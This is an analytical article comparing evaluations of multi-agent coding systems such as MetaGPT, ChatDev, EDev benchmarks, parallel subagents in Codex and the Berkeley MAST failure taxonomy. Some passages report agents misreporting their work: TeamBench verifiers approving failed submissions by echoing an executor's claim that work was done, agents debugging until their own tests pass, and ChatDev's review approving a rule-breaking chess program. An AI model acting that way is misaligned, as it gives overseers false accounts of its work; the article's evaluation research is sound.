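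Differences in scoring don't explain everything. If any grade of 2 or more counts as running, MetaGPT still leads in Hong and colleagues' test, though narrowly, with all seven of its programs running against five of ChatDev's. Who ran the test may also have mattered, since each system wrote considerably more code when its own developers ran it. Developers usually know their own system better than a competitor's, including which settings suit it and how to tell when it has gone wrong. Neither paper contains enough detail to measure how much this mattered.

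Both teams nevertheless drew conclusions about how agents should communicate. Hong and colleagues credited structured messages with reducing information loss. Qian and colleagues attributed ChatDev's lead largely to its use of cooperative conversation instead of instructions that people fixed in advance. Neither experiment tested these explanations, which would have required replacing documents with conversation, or the reverse, while keeping everything else the same, including the model and tasks. The results therefore don't justify choosing one system over the other or concluding that either documents or conversation work better.

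Later comparisons have the same weakness. *MetaAgent* (2025) introduced a system that designs agent teams automatically. It criticised the earlier MetaGPT and ChatDev evaluations as mainly subjective and used objective checkpoints for five programs. MetaGPT averaged 0.35 out of 1, with scores from 0 to 0.75, and the new system scored higher. Checkpoints are an improvement because they can test particular behaviour, but a competitor again chose the tasks and ran the test. *RPG* (2025), which presents another competing system, ran MetaGPT and ChatDev at their default settings but gave coding agents such as Claude Code up to 30 rounds to improve their work. On the behavioural tests of the E2EDev benchmark, MetaGPT scored close to zero.

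### From MetaGPT to Atoms

The open-source project has slowed down. Hong and colleagues' software package page lists version 0.8.2 as the newest release, and its latest news item dates from February 2025. RepoPilot's automated summary, *FoundationAgents/MetaGPT* (2026), put the last code change about four months before June 20, 2026.

The MetaGPT team's research has moved away from the fixed procedure. AFlow, one of its later projects, generates workflows automatically. ChatDev's developers went in a similar direction with their puppeteer. A generated workflow may suit a task better, but an auditor can't assume that it produced a requirements document, or that the document came before the design.

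Researchers still use the original MetaGPT. *REprompt* (2026) tested a prompt-improvement method on the MetaGPT agents that draft requirements and design documents, and *TraceDev* (2026) used MetaGPT and ChatDev as baselines.

The commercial successor is much more active. DeepWisdom, the Chinese company whose chief executive Wu Chenglin started MetaGPT, launched a product called MGX in February 2025 and renamed it Atoms on January 13, 2026. Users describe a website, app or game, and a team of agents builds it. DeepWisdom advertises Atoms as delivering "a company ready to turn a profit". According to The Star's *Ant-backed Chinese AI agent developer DeepWisdom aims to help solo entrepreneurs* (2026), the agents' roles now include a team leader, a data analyst and a specialist in search engine optimisation, and most of the underlying models are open ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek. DeepWisdom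 has since enabled Atoms to create Google Ads campaigns, according to Compare the Cloud's *DeepWisdom's Atoms AI adds Google Ads automation*.

A missed error matters more when an application can go live immediately, as it can with the built-in databases, logins and payments that Cheng describes in *From MetaGPT to Atoms*. The company often mentions a Canadian car mechanic with no programming background who built a robot battle game on a phone. He can check the game by playing it, but someone with the same background who builds an online shop would struggle to judge whether the code protects customers' data, even after trying out the checkout page.

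DeepWisdom says that by September 2025 its users were generating more than 10,000 applications a day. It also gives figures for registered users, visits and revenue, none of which measures how many of the applications do what the users asked.

Wu is more sceptical about dividing work among people. Cheng reports that Wu saw rigid divisions of labour create hidden inefficiencies in his earlier jobs, and that DeepWisdom's core group of fewer than 15 employees works across the front end (what users see), the back end (the servers and data behind it), algorithms and testing to keep handoffs to a minimum. Handoffs between agents take less effort because agents don't spend eight hours a day arguing in meetings, as Wu says some companies do, but a requirement can still be lost in the handoff.

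## E2EDev: testing the finished software requirement by requirement

To measure how often a pipeline loses a requirement, we need a list of requirements and a way to test each one. The E2EDev benchmark provides both for 46 small web applications, such as calculators, form managers and simple games. It has 244 requirements and 703 tests, about three per requirement. Each test opens the finished application in Chrome and clicks, types or drags as a user would.

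*E2EDev* started from open-source projects that already worked. Agents running on GPT-4o read each project's code, drafted requirements and wrote tests. People checked the drafts and revised about 20% of the requirements and nearly half of the test descriptions, mostly because the descriptions were too vague to turn into code. The finished tests all pass on the original projects. E2EDev can therefore take its expected results from a trusted program, which isn't possible for a new Gomoku game.

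### From a requirement to a browser test

One of the applications is a piano. Its first requirement is that when the user clicks a key, the page plays the matching sound file, highlights the key, and removes the highlight after 150 milliseconds. One of the tests for it runs roughly as follows:

- Given that the page has loaded and shows the keys,
- when the user clicks the white key "a",
- then the piano must play the sound, the key must light up, and the light must go out after 150 milliseconds.

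This given-when-then format lets people who can't program judge whether a test describes the right behaviour. A short Python function carries out each step. The first opens the page and waits up to ten seconds for the key to appear, and the second clicks it. Two more check that the key has a highlight and that the highlight is gone 0.15 seconds later.

The function for playing the sound contains only `pass`, a Python command that does nothing, so that step always succeeds and a silent piano would pass the test. Someone who read only the plain-language version would reasonably believe the test covered the sound.

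A working piano can also fail the test. The test finds the key by a hidden label in the page's code, which every system is instructed to include. But the piano instructions give two spellings of the label's name, `data-testid` and `data-test-id`, and the test works only with the first, so a program that used the second would fail.

Such flaws don't seem to dominate the results. When people tried a sample of the generated programs, their verdicts agreed with the automatic tests at a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The human raters agreed with each other at 0.86.

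### Why every test has to pass

A program meets a requirement only if it passes all of that requirement's tests. Its requirement accuracy is the fraction of the project's requirements that it meets.

This rule exists because a feature can work in the ordinary case and still be broken. In one of the calculators, pressing an operator button must add the operator to the display, but if the user presses several in a row, only the last one should stay. A calculator that displays "5+×3" passes the test for a single operator but fails the test for several in a row. Averaging the two results would give it half a point for a requirement it doesn't meet.

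The rule is strict because some requirements have seven tests, and one faulty test is enough to reject a good program. The researchers therefore also report the share of all tests passed and a version of requirement accuracy that gives partial credit. For a plain prompt to GPT-4o, partial credit raises the score from 46% to 73%. Many of the failed requirements were evidently implemented in some form, but with errors in the details.

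### Results

The benchmark compares a plain prompt with several systems. GPT-Engineer is a single agent. Self-Collaboration has an analyst, a coder and a tester, while MapCoder's four agents recall similar projects, plan, write code and debug it. *E2Edev* contains these results for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models:

| System | Requirements met | Tests passed | Cost per project | Seconds |
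|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 48.7% | 63.1% | $0.015 | 53 |
| GPT-Engineer | 53.8% | 69.4% | $0.016 | 59 |
| Self-Collaboration | 49.0% | 61.5% | $0.014 | 75 |
| MapCoder | 49.6% | 65.7% | $0.099 | 129 |
| ChatDev | 44.7% | 58.1% | $0.174 | 335 |
| MetaGPT | 5.4% | 10.7% | $0.090 | 366 |

GPT-Engineer, the single agent, did best, and ChatDev did slightly worse than the plain prompt. E2EDev repeated the comparison with five other models. GPT-Engineer beat the plain prompt with five of the six models, while ChatDev beat it with only two, though once by a clear margin (43.2% against 35.8% with Qwen2.5-70B). MetaGPT met no requirements with GPT-4o or with three of the other models.

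Newer models would probably raise all the scores, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. But the ranking comes from tasks that suit a plain prompt. The researchers chose projects that a person could evaluate in about five minutes, and a model can write a program of that size in one answer. The requirements are also already detailed, averaging 64 words each, so a product manager agent can add little and could lose much of the information in them.

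The researchers argue that a system that struggles with simple web pages is unlikely to cope with harder software. That is a fair reading of the low scores overall, but it doesn't settle whether pipelines would overtake a single prompt on software too large to write in one go, where dividing the work should help most.

An appendix adds results for two general coding agents, OpenHands and SWE-Agent. OpenHands met 43.5% of the requirements with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 39.3% with GPT-4o, while SWE-Agent met 44.7% and 40.8%. Both agents did worse than the plain prompt with each model. OpenHands normally gets feedback from a person as it works, but here it ran once without any. SWE-Agent normally repairs existing projects, so the researchers rewrote its prompt to make it build new ones.

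### What the extra money buys

ChatDev cost about 11 times as much per project as GPT-Engineer, or 13 times as much per requirement met. With GPT-4o, ChatDev used an average of 53,912 input tokens and 5,996 output tokens per project, over nearly 16 turns of dialogue between its agents.

Some of that dialogue served no purpose. A ChatDev conversation ends when an agent writes a fixed closing line, but the models often got the line slightly wrong, for example by adding a space, so the agents kept talking. In code review, every model used the maximum number of turns. An auditor therefore can't assume that a long review in ChatDev's log was a careful one.

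Seventeen cents is still very little compared with a programmer's wages, and a user would gladly pay it for a better program. But the same money would buy ten attempts by GPT-Engineer, and a user with tests could keep the best one.

### Why the programs failed

To find out what went wrong, experts examined 360 generated projects, covering ten tasks for every combination of six systems and six models. They tried each program in a browser, read its code, and sorted the failed requirements into four groups:

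- **Code inconsistency:** the parts don't fit together, such as a button that calls an empty or missing function.
- **Missing requirement:** nothing in the program corresponds to it.
- **Misaligned requirement:** the feature exists but works differently, such as a delete button where the user asked for a right-click.
- **Detail mismatch:** the feature mostly works but fails in unusual cases.

With three of the models, including GPT-4o, ChatDev and the plain prompt left out the most requirements. The researchers say ChatDev omitted requirements because its programmer agent gets only high-level guidance from the executive agent, not the detailed requirements.

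There are reasons to doubt this. Elsewhere in the same analysis, the researchers credit ChatDev with repeating the original requirements to its agents, and they counted no missing requirements for it with GPT-4o mini or Qwen2.5-7B. In a copy of ChatDev's early code, the coding step puts the user's entire request into the programmer's prompt. If the tested version works the same way, the programmer did have the requirements, but no agent had analyzed them, because the step called "demand analysis" only settles what kind of product to build.

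The calculator shows how such an omission can matter. ChatDev's design described a function for the operator buttons as adding the operator to the display, but didn't mention several operators in a row, and the finished calculator got that case wrong. Self-Collaboration's plan mentioned that case, and its calculator passed with GPT-4o. A reviewer who compared ChatDev's design with the request could have caught the fault before any code existed.

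### Documents for a program nobody built

MetaGPT's failures give more reason to doubt that a program can be checked by reading its documents. Code inconsistency accounted for 44% of the failures, and in more than 43% of those cases the engineer agent had not followed the file structure that the architect prescribed. Nearly a fifth of all failures therefore involved code that departed from the design.

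The documents also departed from the request. MetaGPT's instructions tell the product manager agent to restate the original requirements, but the agent repeatedly rewrote or compressed them. The researchers partly blame this for the requirements that the programs omitted or only partly implemented, which make up most of the remaining failures. MetaGPT's fixed document format guarantees a requirements section, but the product manager can still fill it with the wrong requirements.

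A person who approves MetaGPT's design may therefore be approving a program that the engineer agent didn't build, based on requirements the user didn't give. This undermines the claim that intermediate artefacts make a pipeline transparent. They are good evidence of what the agents planned, but they are evidence about the program only after somebody has checked the requirements document against the request and the code against the design.

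A short script that checks whether the planned files exist could have caught many of MetaGPT's departures from its design, but it would have missed a planned file containing the wrong code. Some newer pipelines go further and record which code implements which requirement.

### Where dividing the work helped

The hand analysis also produced a result in favour of multi-agent systems, which had fewer misaligned requirements. The researchers attribute this to the planning step, in which an agent identifies the main parts of the page and what each should do before another agent writes the code. The failures with GPT-4o mini show how large the effect was for one model:

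| System | Inconsistent code | Missing | Misaligned | Wrong details | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0 | 3 | 9 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-Engineer | 2 | 1 | 13 | 18 | 34 |
| Self-Collaboration | 1 | 0 | 12 | 20 | 33 |
| MapCoder | 1 | 0 | 3 | 26 | 30 |
| ChatDev | 3 | 0 | 8 | 24 | 35 |
| MetaGPT | 36 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 54 |

MapCoder cut misaligned requirements from nine to three, but ChatDev hardly improved on the plain prompt and Self-Collaboration did worse. MetaGPT had none, but this is little evidence of success because a feature has to exist before it can work incorrectly. Apart from MetaGPT's, the totals are close together. Planning seems to have turned some misunderstandings into smaller mistakes, which helps somewhat if the user is willing to fix them.

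These counts aren't fully reliable. The paper gives the number of raters as four in one place and five in another. With Qwen2.5-7B, the table lists 27 failures for ChatDev, the fewest of any system, although ChatDev passed just 11% of requirements in the automatic tests with that model.

Hu and colleagues found a larger benefit from dividing the work differently. Their system, EvoMAC, splits it by feature instead of by company role, so each coding agent writes part of the program. With GPT-4o mini, replacing one coding agent with such a team raised the share of basic game requirements met from 43% to 68%, before any testing. Results for websites barely changed.

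They then added agents that gave feedback on the code. When the feedback came from running tests that other agents had written, the game score rose to 78%. When agents gave feedback without running anything, the score fell to 56%, lower than with no feedback. For the games, running the code instead of only discussing it made about as much difference as using several coders instead of one. However, the game results vary a lot between runs, and EvoMAC is Hu and colleagues' own system.

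### Is MetaGPT's score fair?

MetaGPT's developers reported near-flawless programs, so its score of zero may reflect a problem with the test. The web setting is one possible cause, since Hong and colleagues acknowledge that MetaGPT can't fully handle user interfaces and front ends because it has no agents or visual tools for them. However, their own tasks included web versions of 2048 and Flappy Bird, which their graders gave 4 and 3 out of 4, respectively.

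MetaGPT also did badly outside the web when Hu and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o mini. It met 17% of the basic requirements for games and none of the advanced ones, while the model alone met 43% and 30%. MetaGPT's website scores were 15.41% and zero. AgentVerse, another multi-agent system, got the same website scores, which suggests that even a broken site passes about 15% of the basic tests.

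Nor is the all-or-nothing rule to blame. With partial credit, MetaGPT's score on E2EDev with GPT-4o is still below 1%.

The hidden labels are a more plausible cause of the failures. A product manager agent that shortens the requirements could easily drop them, and the browser tests would then fail however well the program worked. But the human raters could use the programs without the labels, and they still found missing files and syntax errors. The ten sampled projects appear to contain 54 requirements, and the raters counted 54 failures for MetaGPT running on GPT-4o mini.

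The version and its tools probably mattered. The researchers ran the official software unchanged but don't give a release number. Its engineer agent has to call tools as well as write code, and its prompt has more than ten times as much text about tools as about coding. The researchers think this explains many of the syntax errors. If they are right, a better prompt might fix much of the problem without changing the agents' roles.

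Their rerun of HumanEval, the benchmark of single Python functions, also points to the set-up:

| Test by | Model | Model alone | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-4 | 72.4–81.2% | 85.9% |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| *E2Edev* | GPT-4o mini | 84.2% | 50.6% |
| *E2Edev* | GPT-4o | 89.0% | 45.7% |
| *E2Edev* | Qwen2.5-Max | 89.6% | 82.3% |

With the same model and benchmark, MetaGPT scored 88.4% in Hong and colleagues' test and 50.6% in *E2EDev*'s. Hong and colleagues had slightly modified the prompts to fit the required answer format, whereas *E2EDev* deliberately made no adjustments. *E2EDev* argues that its low scores match the untuned results in the MetaGPT paper's appendix. The appendix doesn't support this, because those results are for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 without MetaGPT.

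In the rerun with GPT-4o, nearly 30% of MetaGPT's answers had the wrong function name. The task specifies the name, but the agents changed it while analysing the requirements or planning the design, so the test couldn't find the function even when its logic was right. This is a smaller fault than wrong logic, but any other code that calls the function by its specified name would break too.

Renaming can't account for everything. The researchers also used HumanEval-ET, which has the same tasks but more tests for each. Most systems lost around ten percentage points on it, but MetaGPT with Qwen2.5-Max dropped from 82.3% to 6.1%. The cause is more likely some mismatch between MetaGPT's output and the test script, since extra tests are unlikely to expose errors in nearly all of one system's working functions when most of the other systems' functions still pass.

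The near-zero result on E2EDev is therefore good reason to doubt that MetaGPT, used as installed, can meet a long list of exact requirements. It is much weaker evidence against writing software through structured documents, because the systems differed in their tools, prompts and output formats as well as their roles. Separating these effects requires an experiment that gives every workflow the same tools, as Zeng and colleagues did with the similarly named E2EDevBench.

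## E2EDevBench: the same tools under different workflows

Single-agent and multi-agent systems have different tools partly because their builders have different priorities. Builders of single agents tend to concentrate on tools for searching, editing and running code, while builders of multi-agent systems concentrate on roles and handovers and often leave the tools simple. In November 2025, Zeng and colleagues removed this difference by building three workflows on the single-agent system SWE-Agent, so that every agent had the same tools.

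### Fifty packages, three workflows

The tasks in E2EDevBench come from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Zeng and colleagues sampled ten packages from each quarter between early 2024 and early 2025, after discarding any that wouldn't run in a sealed environment. The packages average 19 files, 2,011 lines of code and 120 tests. For each package, a language model drafted a requirements document from the code and README, and people corrected the draft. The agents received only this document, without the tests or any outline of the code.

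The three workflows divide the job differently:

- A single agent reads the requirements, writes code and tests, and debugs until the tests pass.
- A developer agent writes all the code without testing it. A tester agent then writes tests from the requirements and debugs until they pass.
- A designer agent writes a design document first. The developer gets both the design and the original requirements, and a tester follows. This is the closest of the three to MetaGPT and the waterfall model.

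The packages' original tests can't run directly on a new program because its files and function names are different. A separate agent therefore adapted the tests to each program, and technical restrictions kept it from changing the program. A model then read the test results, the code and the requirements, and marked each requirement "implemented" or "not implemented". It did this three times, and a requirement counted as met only if it was marked "implemented" every time.

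| Workflow | Model | Requirements met | Tests passed | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.5% | 76.6% | $6.67 |
| Single agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.0% | 76.2% | $6.48 |
| Developer, tester | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5% | 75.4% | $6.22 |
| Developer, tester | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 80.0% | $7.05 |
| Designer, developer, tester | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.6% | 67.2% | $5.86 |
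| Designer, developer, tester | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.8% | 63.3% | $4.85 |

The test column appears to combine the adapted tests with the ones the agents wrote for themselves, which makes it flattering.

### The designer did the damage

Splitting development from testing raised Pro's score by more than ten points, at an extra cost of 57 cents per project, but lowered Flash's score by three points. Zeng and colleagues average the two models and conclude that the developer-tester workflow is best, but the effect reverses between two models from the same family, so it is weak support for a general rule.

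The researchers think a single agent starts testing too early, then gets absorbed in fixing small errors and neglects the remaining requirements. It wrote its first test at about step 12, compared with step 28 in the developer-tester workflow. Pro's code output fits this explanation, since it wrote 209 lines alone and 328 with the work split, in about the same number of steps. Flash wrote less with the work split, 308 lines compared with 533 alone. Each model did better under the workflow in which it wrote more code.

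Adding a designer lowered scores by 21 points with Pro and 23 with Flash. With a designer, Pro's programs had nearly 14 files instead of seven but were hardly any longer, so the design seems to have added structure without adding features. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the developer treated the design as authoritative and stopped consulting the requirements it had also been given. Anything the designer overlooked or misread would then carry over into the program. The researchers didn't compare the designs with the requirements, so this explanation remains a hypothesis, though it resembles what happened when MetaGPT's product manager rewrote the user's request.

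### Missing features and easy tests

The best combination met only about half the requirements. To find out why, Zeng and colleagues sorted 1,000 unmet requirements from the Pro runs. A model proposed labels, and people corrected them.

| What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|
| The feature is missing | 32.4% |
| The feature is only partly there | 18.1% |
| The feature is complete but behaves incorrectly | 34.1% |
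| Another broken or missing feature blocks it | 15.3% |

The E2EDevBench paper concludes that omission is a bigger problem than wrong code. This holds only if partial features count as omissions, because incorrect features are the largest single class. The paper attributes 28% of the failures to requirements the agent overlooked, 22% to requirements it misunderstood, and only 3% to problems that were technically too hard for it. The designer workflow probably inflates the first two figures, because it accounts for about 42% of the unmet requirements in the Pro runs.

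The same pattern appears with newer models. Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, had agent teams build ten web applications and examined 1,440 failed checks. Missing features made up 24% of them and incomplete logic another 32%. In one typical case, deleting an account logged the user out but left the user's messages in place.

The agents' own tests did little to reveal such gaps. Programs passed 93% of the tests their agents had written, but only 60% of the adapted ones. The 93% is weak evidence of quality because the agents kept debugging until their tests passed, and the 60% may partly reflect errors that the adapting agent introduced into the tests. Zeng and colleagues name weak self-checking as a main bottleneck, yet they list it as the root cause of only 5.7% of failures. Better tests might have exposed many of the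 other failures, but the agents would still have had to fix them.

### How reliable is a model as judge?

All the requirement scores come from a model's verdicts. To check those verdicts, three graduate students in computer science independently marked 546 requirements from ten of the generated projects. The model agreed with each student on 76% to 84% of the requirements, nearly as often as the students agreed with one another (78% to 88%).

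Agreement on roughly four verdicts in five is less impressive than it sounds, because two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. At that rate, the judge isn't reliable enough to decide whether a particular program meets a particular requirement. Averages over 50 projects are more reliable. Judging errors are very unlikely to explain a 20-point drop, but they could explain a three-point difference.

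Shared mistakes are also a risk here, as with reviewer agents, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was used to prepare the dataset, adapt the tests, judge the results and write half of the programs. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own code much, since Flash outscored it when each worked alone.

Ren and colleagues' automated grader has more evidence to work with because it opens and uses the finished website. Its scores for student projects had a rank correlation of 0.87 with teaching assistants' scores. This shows that it can put whole projects in roughly the right order, which is easier than judging each requirement correctly.

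Models do much worse when they must approve or reject a whole submission. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided work among a planner that reads the full requirements, an executor that edits the code and a verifier that gives the final verdict. File permissions stopped any agent from doing another's job. The verifiers approved 49% of the submissions that failed a fixed set of tests. Some approved without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that the work was done. In a separate experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points.

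The verifiers were small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger ones may do better. They also had a harder task than Zeng and colleagues' judge, because missing one fault is enough to make a verdict on the whole submission wrong.

### Stronger models still miss something

The models in E2EDevBench date from 2025, and newer ones build much better software. In September 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*GAMEASG-BENCH*) asked nine agents, each working alone, to build 47 browser games. Each game had to include an interface that let tests set up a position, make a player's move and read the result. People wrote the tests in advance and confirmed that a reference version of each game passed all the required tests.

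Some checks search the source code for required elements, and others run the game in a browser, sometimes with real mouse and touch input. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed an average of 98.0% of the source checks and 93.2% of the browser checks. But it passed every required check in only 26 of the 47 games, or 55%.

The gap is mostly arithmetic. An average game has about seven source checks, two checks that it starts properly and eleven checks of its core rules, and the strict score requires all of them. GPT-6 Astra passed 98.0%, 99.0% and 92.7% of these, respectively. If each check failed independently, the chance of a perfect game would be about:

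0.98⁷ × 0.99² × 0.927¹¹ ≈ 0.37

That would give 17 perfect games. The actual number is higher because failures cluster. For example, one broken mechanism can cause several checks to fail in the same game without affecting other games.

A strict failure can be trivial or make a game unplayable. Seven of GPT-6 Astra's games failed a source check, which can happen even when a game is playable. At least 14 others failed a required check in the browser. One was *Diner Dasher*, in which the player serves customers by dragging food to them. The game passed all its source checks and started normally, but dragging with a mouse or a finger did nothing. This breaks the game for players, but it counts as only a couple of failed checks out of many in an average.

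Even extensive tests written by the agents can miss such faults. DeepSeek-V4-Flash built a driving game in which time stopped whenever a test loaded a prepared position. Its tests of prepared positions moved the clock forward manually, and its test of real driving started from a fresh page. They all passed because none tested real driving from a prepared position.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much tools matter. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 18 games with full tool access, but only six to nine when it could not run the games in a browser. It completed 18 in each of two coding programs, Claude Code and Codex, but only ten games were the same. Differences this large can easily hide the effect of a workflow, which is why Zeng and colleagues needed a common base.

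### One agent or several for the same money

Zeng and colleagues gave each workflow the same tools but not the same budget. The best comparison with equal budgets is *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, November 2026). In OpenAI's Codex, a main agent can start subagents that work in parallel on the same files. The subagents have no fixed company roles, and the main agent decides what to delegate.

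Lyu and colleagues ran the same models with and without subagents on 30 randomly chosen tasks from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, the agent builds a Python library from a written specification. In ProgramBench, it recreates a finished program that it can run but whose code it can't read. Both benchmarks hide the tests used for scoring.

| Benchmark and model | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, with subagents | Cost, one agent | Cost, with subagents |
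|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Adding subagents raised scores by one to five points but cost about three to four times as much. At equal spending, the single agent did as well or better. After $3 on ProgramBench, for example, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 68% of the tests, while the version with subagents didn't yet have a program that passed any. Even the largest gain is uncertain, since one of the 30 tasks accounted for more than half of it.

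Subagents helped more on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, where they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. Lyu and colleagues noticed that the single agent tended to stop as soon as its own checks passed, so they told it to try out all the original program's functions before writing code and to check each recorded behaviour before finishing. This instruction raised the average score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%. On the median task, however, it raised the score by only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for subagents.

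With GPT-6.1 Sol, which works longer before it stops, subagents added only 2.8 points and the instruction didn't help. Much of the benefit of extra agents therefore seems to have come from extra checking, which newer models increasingly do on their own. This kind of checking needs a finished program to compare against, which most new software doesn't have.

Other studies also find that dividing the work uses more tokens and only sometimes improves results. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, tested three coding products on 354 tasks with the same time limit. Using subagents changed the share of fully solved tasks by between −11.9 and +2.3 percentage points and multiplied token use by 1.4 to 3.3. In one run, the main agent divided 22 commands of a program among 20 subagents and waited for all of them. It acted as if they had two hours, but the whole task had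 a limit of 40 minutes, so it never assembled or tested the result.

*When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) describes a system that accounts for connections between files when assigning them to agents. It passed 68% of the tests, more than a single agent working through the files in order, and cost $0.18 per project instead of $0.25. Claude Code's agent teams, which organised themselves, passed only 54%.

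Planning agents can also help, unlike the designer in E2EDevBench. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found that planning was the most valuable job to delegate on ProgramBench. A lead agent that delegated only the planning did as well as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost. Their planners ran the original program to learn how it behaved, which gave the lead agent new information, whereas Zeng and colleagues' designer only reworked a document that the developer could already read. On another benchmark, where the task came with an outline of the code, delegating the planning was not the best choice.

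Dividing the work also changed how the code was organized. In one long run by Lyu and colleagues, a single agent put all 7,728 lines of a program in one file, while the version with subagents used 22 files. Smaller files are usually easier to review, although the researchers didn't test this. Problems arose where the parts had to connect. When the agents built an interpreter for the Lua programming language, each of nine subagents wrote one standard library and the main agent wrote the core. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent was assigned to provide it. That omission accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent's version passed.

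## The Berkeley study: why the pipelines fail

Explaining what went wrong with the Lua interpreter required looking at how the agents had divided the work, which test scores alone would not have shown. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Their team, based mainly at UC Berkeley, collected logs from ChatDev, MetaGPT and five other multi-agent systems, and used them to draw up a list of the ways such systems fail, called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy).

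### From 150 logs to 14 kinds of failure

The list came from 150 logs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Six expert annotators studied them using grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers start without fixed categories, write down what they see, and keep regrouping their notes until new material stops changing the groups. The Berkeley team identified 14 kinds of failure, or "failure modes".

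Annotators then labelled the same logs separately, to see whether different people would apply the categories in the same way. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two annotators each mark a certain failure in a fifth of the logs at random, they will both mark it in 4% of the logs and both leave it unmarked in 64%, so they will agree on 68%. To reach a kappa of 0.88, they would have to agree on about 96%.

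That agreement is high, but the published data from this exercise contain only 19 records, from several rounds in which the annotators cut the list from 18 modes to 14. The result shows that people who had worked with the definitions could apply them consistently, though a newcomer might find it harder.

Reading 1,642 logs of that length was impractical, so the researchers used a language model to label the full dataset. Its recall against human labels was 0.77, meaning that it found 77% of the failures that people had found. If a log contains three failures, and the model's chance of finding each is independent of the others, it will find all three less than half the time (0.77³ ≈ 0.46). A log without any labels may therefore still contain a failure.

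The model also raises some false alarms, which push the count up, so the real total isn't necessarily 1.3 times (1/0.77) the published one. The shares of the different failure modes may be wrong too. The model probably misses more cases where a reviewer approved faulty code, which are hard to notice without understanding the code, than cases where an agent repeated a step, which are easy to spot in a log.

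### What went wrong

| Group | Failure mode | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a step already done | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's instructions | 11.8% |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Acting outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
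| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking when something is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Checking, but wrongly | 9.1% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of the labelled failures, not of the runs. These failures come from mathematics problems and general assistant tasks as well as software.

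Few of these failures need a second agent. Ignoring another agent and withholding information from one together make up less than 3% of them. The most common failure in the misalignment group is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can happen just as easily when an agent works alone. Few requirements seem to get lost in handovers between agents, though some of these losses may be labelled as other failures. If an architect agent drops a requirement from its summary and the programmer agent never implements it, a judge could reasonably label that as disobeying the task.

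ChatDev's overlong conversations in E2EDev's tests are an example of not recognising when to stop.

### A word game and a chess program

For the software logs, the Berkeley team wrote its own set of programming requests, ProgramDev. The team chose fairly easy tasks, including tic-tac-toe, Sudoku and chess. Descriptions and finished solutions for these are common online, so the models had almost certainly seen many in training. ChatDev still produced a correct program only 33.3% of the time.

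One request was for a version of Wordle, the game in which players guess a five-letter word. The instructions clearly ruled out a fixed list of words, but ChatDev's finished program had one anyway. A user wouldn't notice this by playing, because the first game would look normal whether the word came from a short list or from an online dictionary. A reviewer who compared the code with the request should find the fault in seconds.

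The chess program compiled and passed ChatDev's review, but it broke the rules of chess. The review had focused on whether the code compiled, which doesn't show whether the program allows illegal moves, such as a bishop jumping over a pawn.

Chess is one of the easiest games to test properly. Unlike Gomoku, it has a single published set of rules, which any current model can state. White has exactly 20 legal first moves, so one test could check that the program lists 20. Another could try to move a bishop on the first turn, when its own pawns block it, and check that the program rejects the move. ChatDev's agents could have written either test, but the pipeline's step for catching faults didn't require them to check the program against the rules of chess.

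### Three ways for a check to fail

Ending too early accounts for 6.2%. In these cases the agents stop before they have finished the task, and possibly before the last check. Missing or incomplete checks account for 8.2%. The chess program fits best in this category, because it was checked, but only against a standard that a broken game could meet.

Wrong checks account for 9.1%. In these cases an agent checked the work but got the answer wrong, for example by declaring that a function handles diagonals when it doesn't. This is the worst of the three for an auditor, because the log contains a confident approval that looks exactly like a correct one. A run that ended early leaves an obvious gap in the log, and an incomplete check at least leaves a record of what the reviewer looked at.

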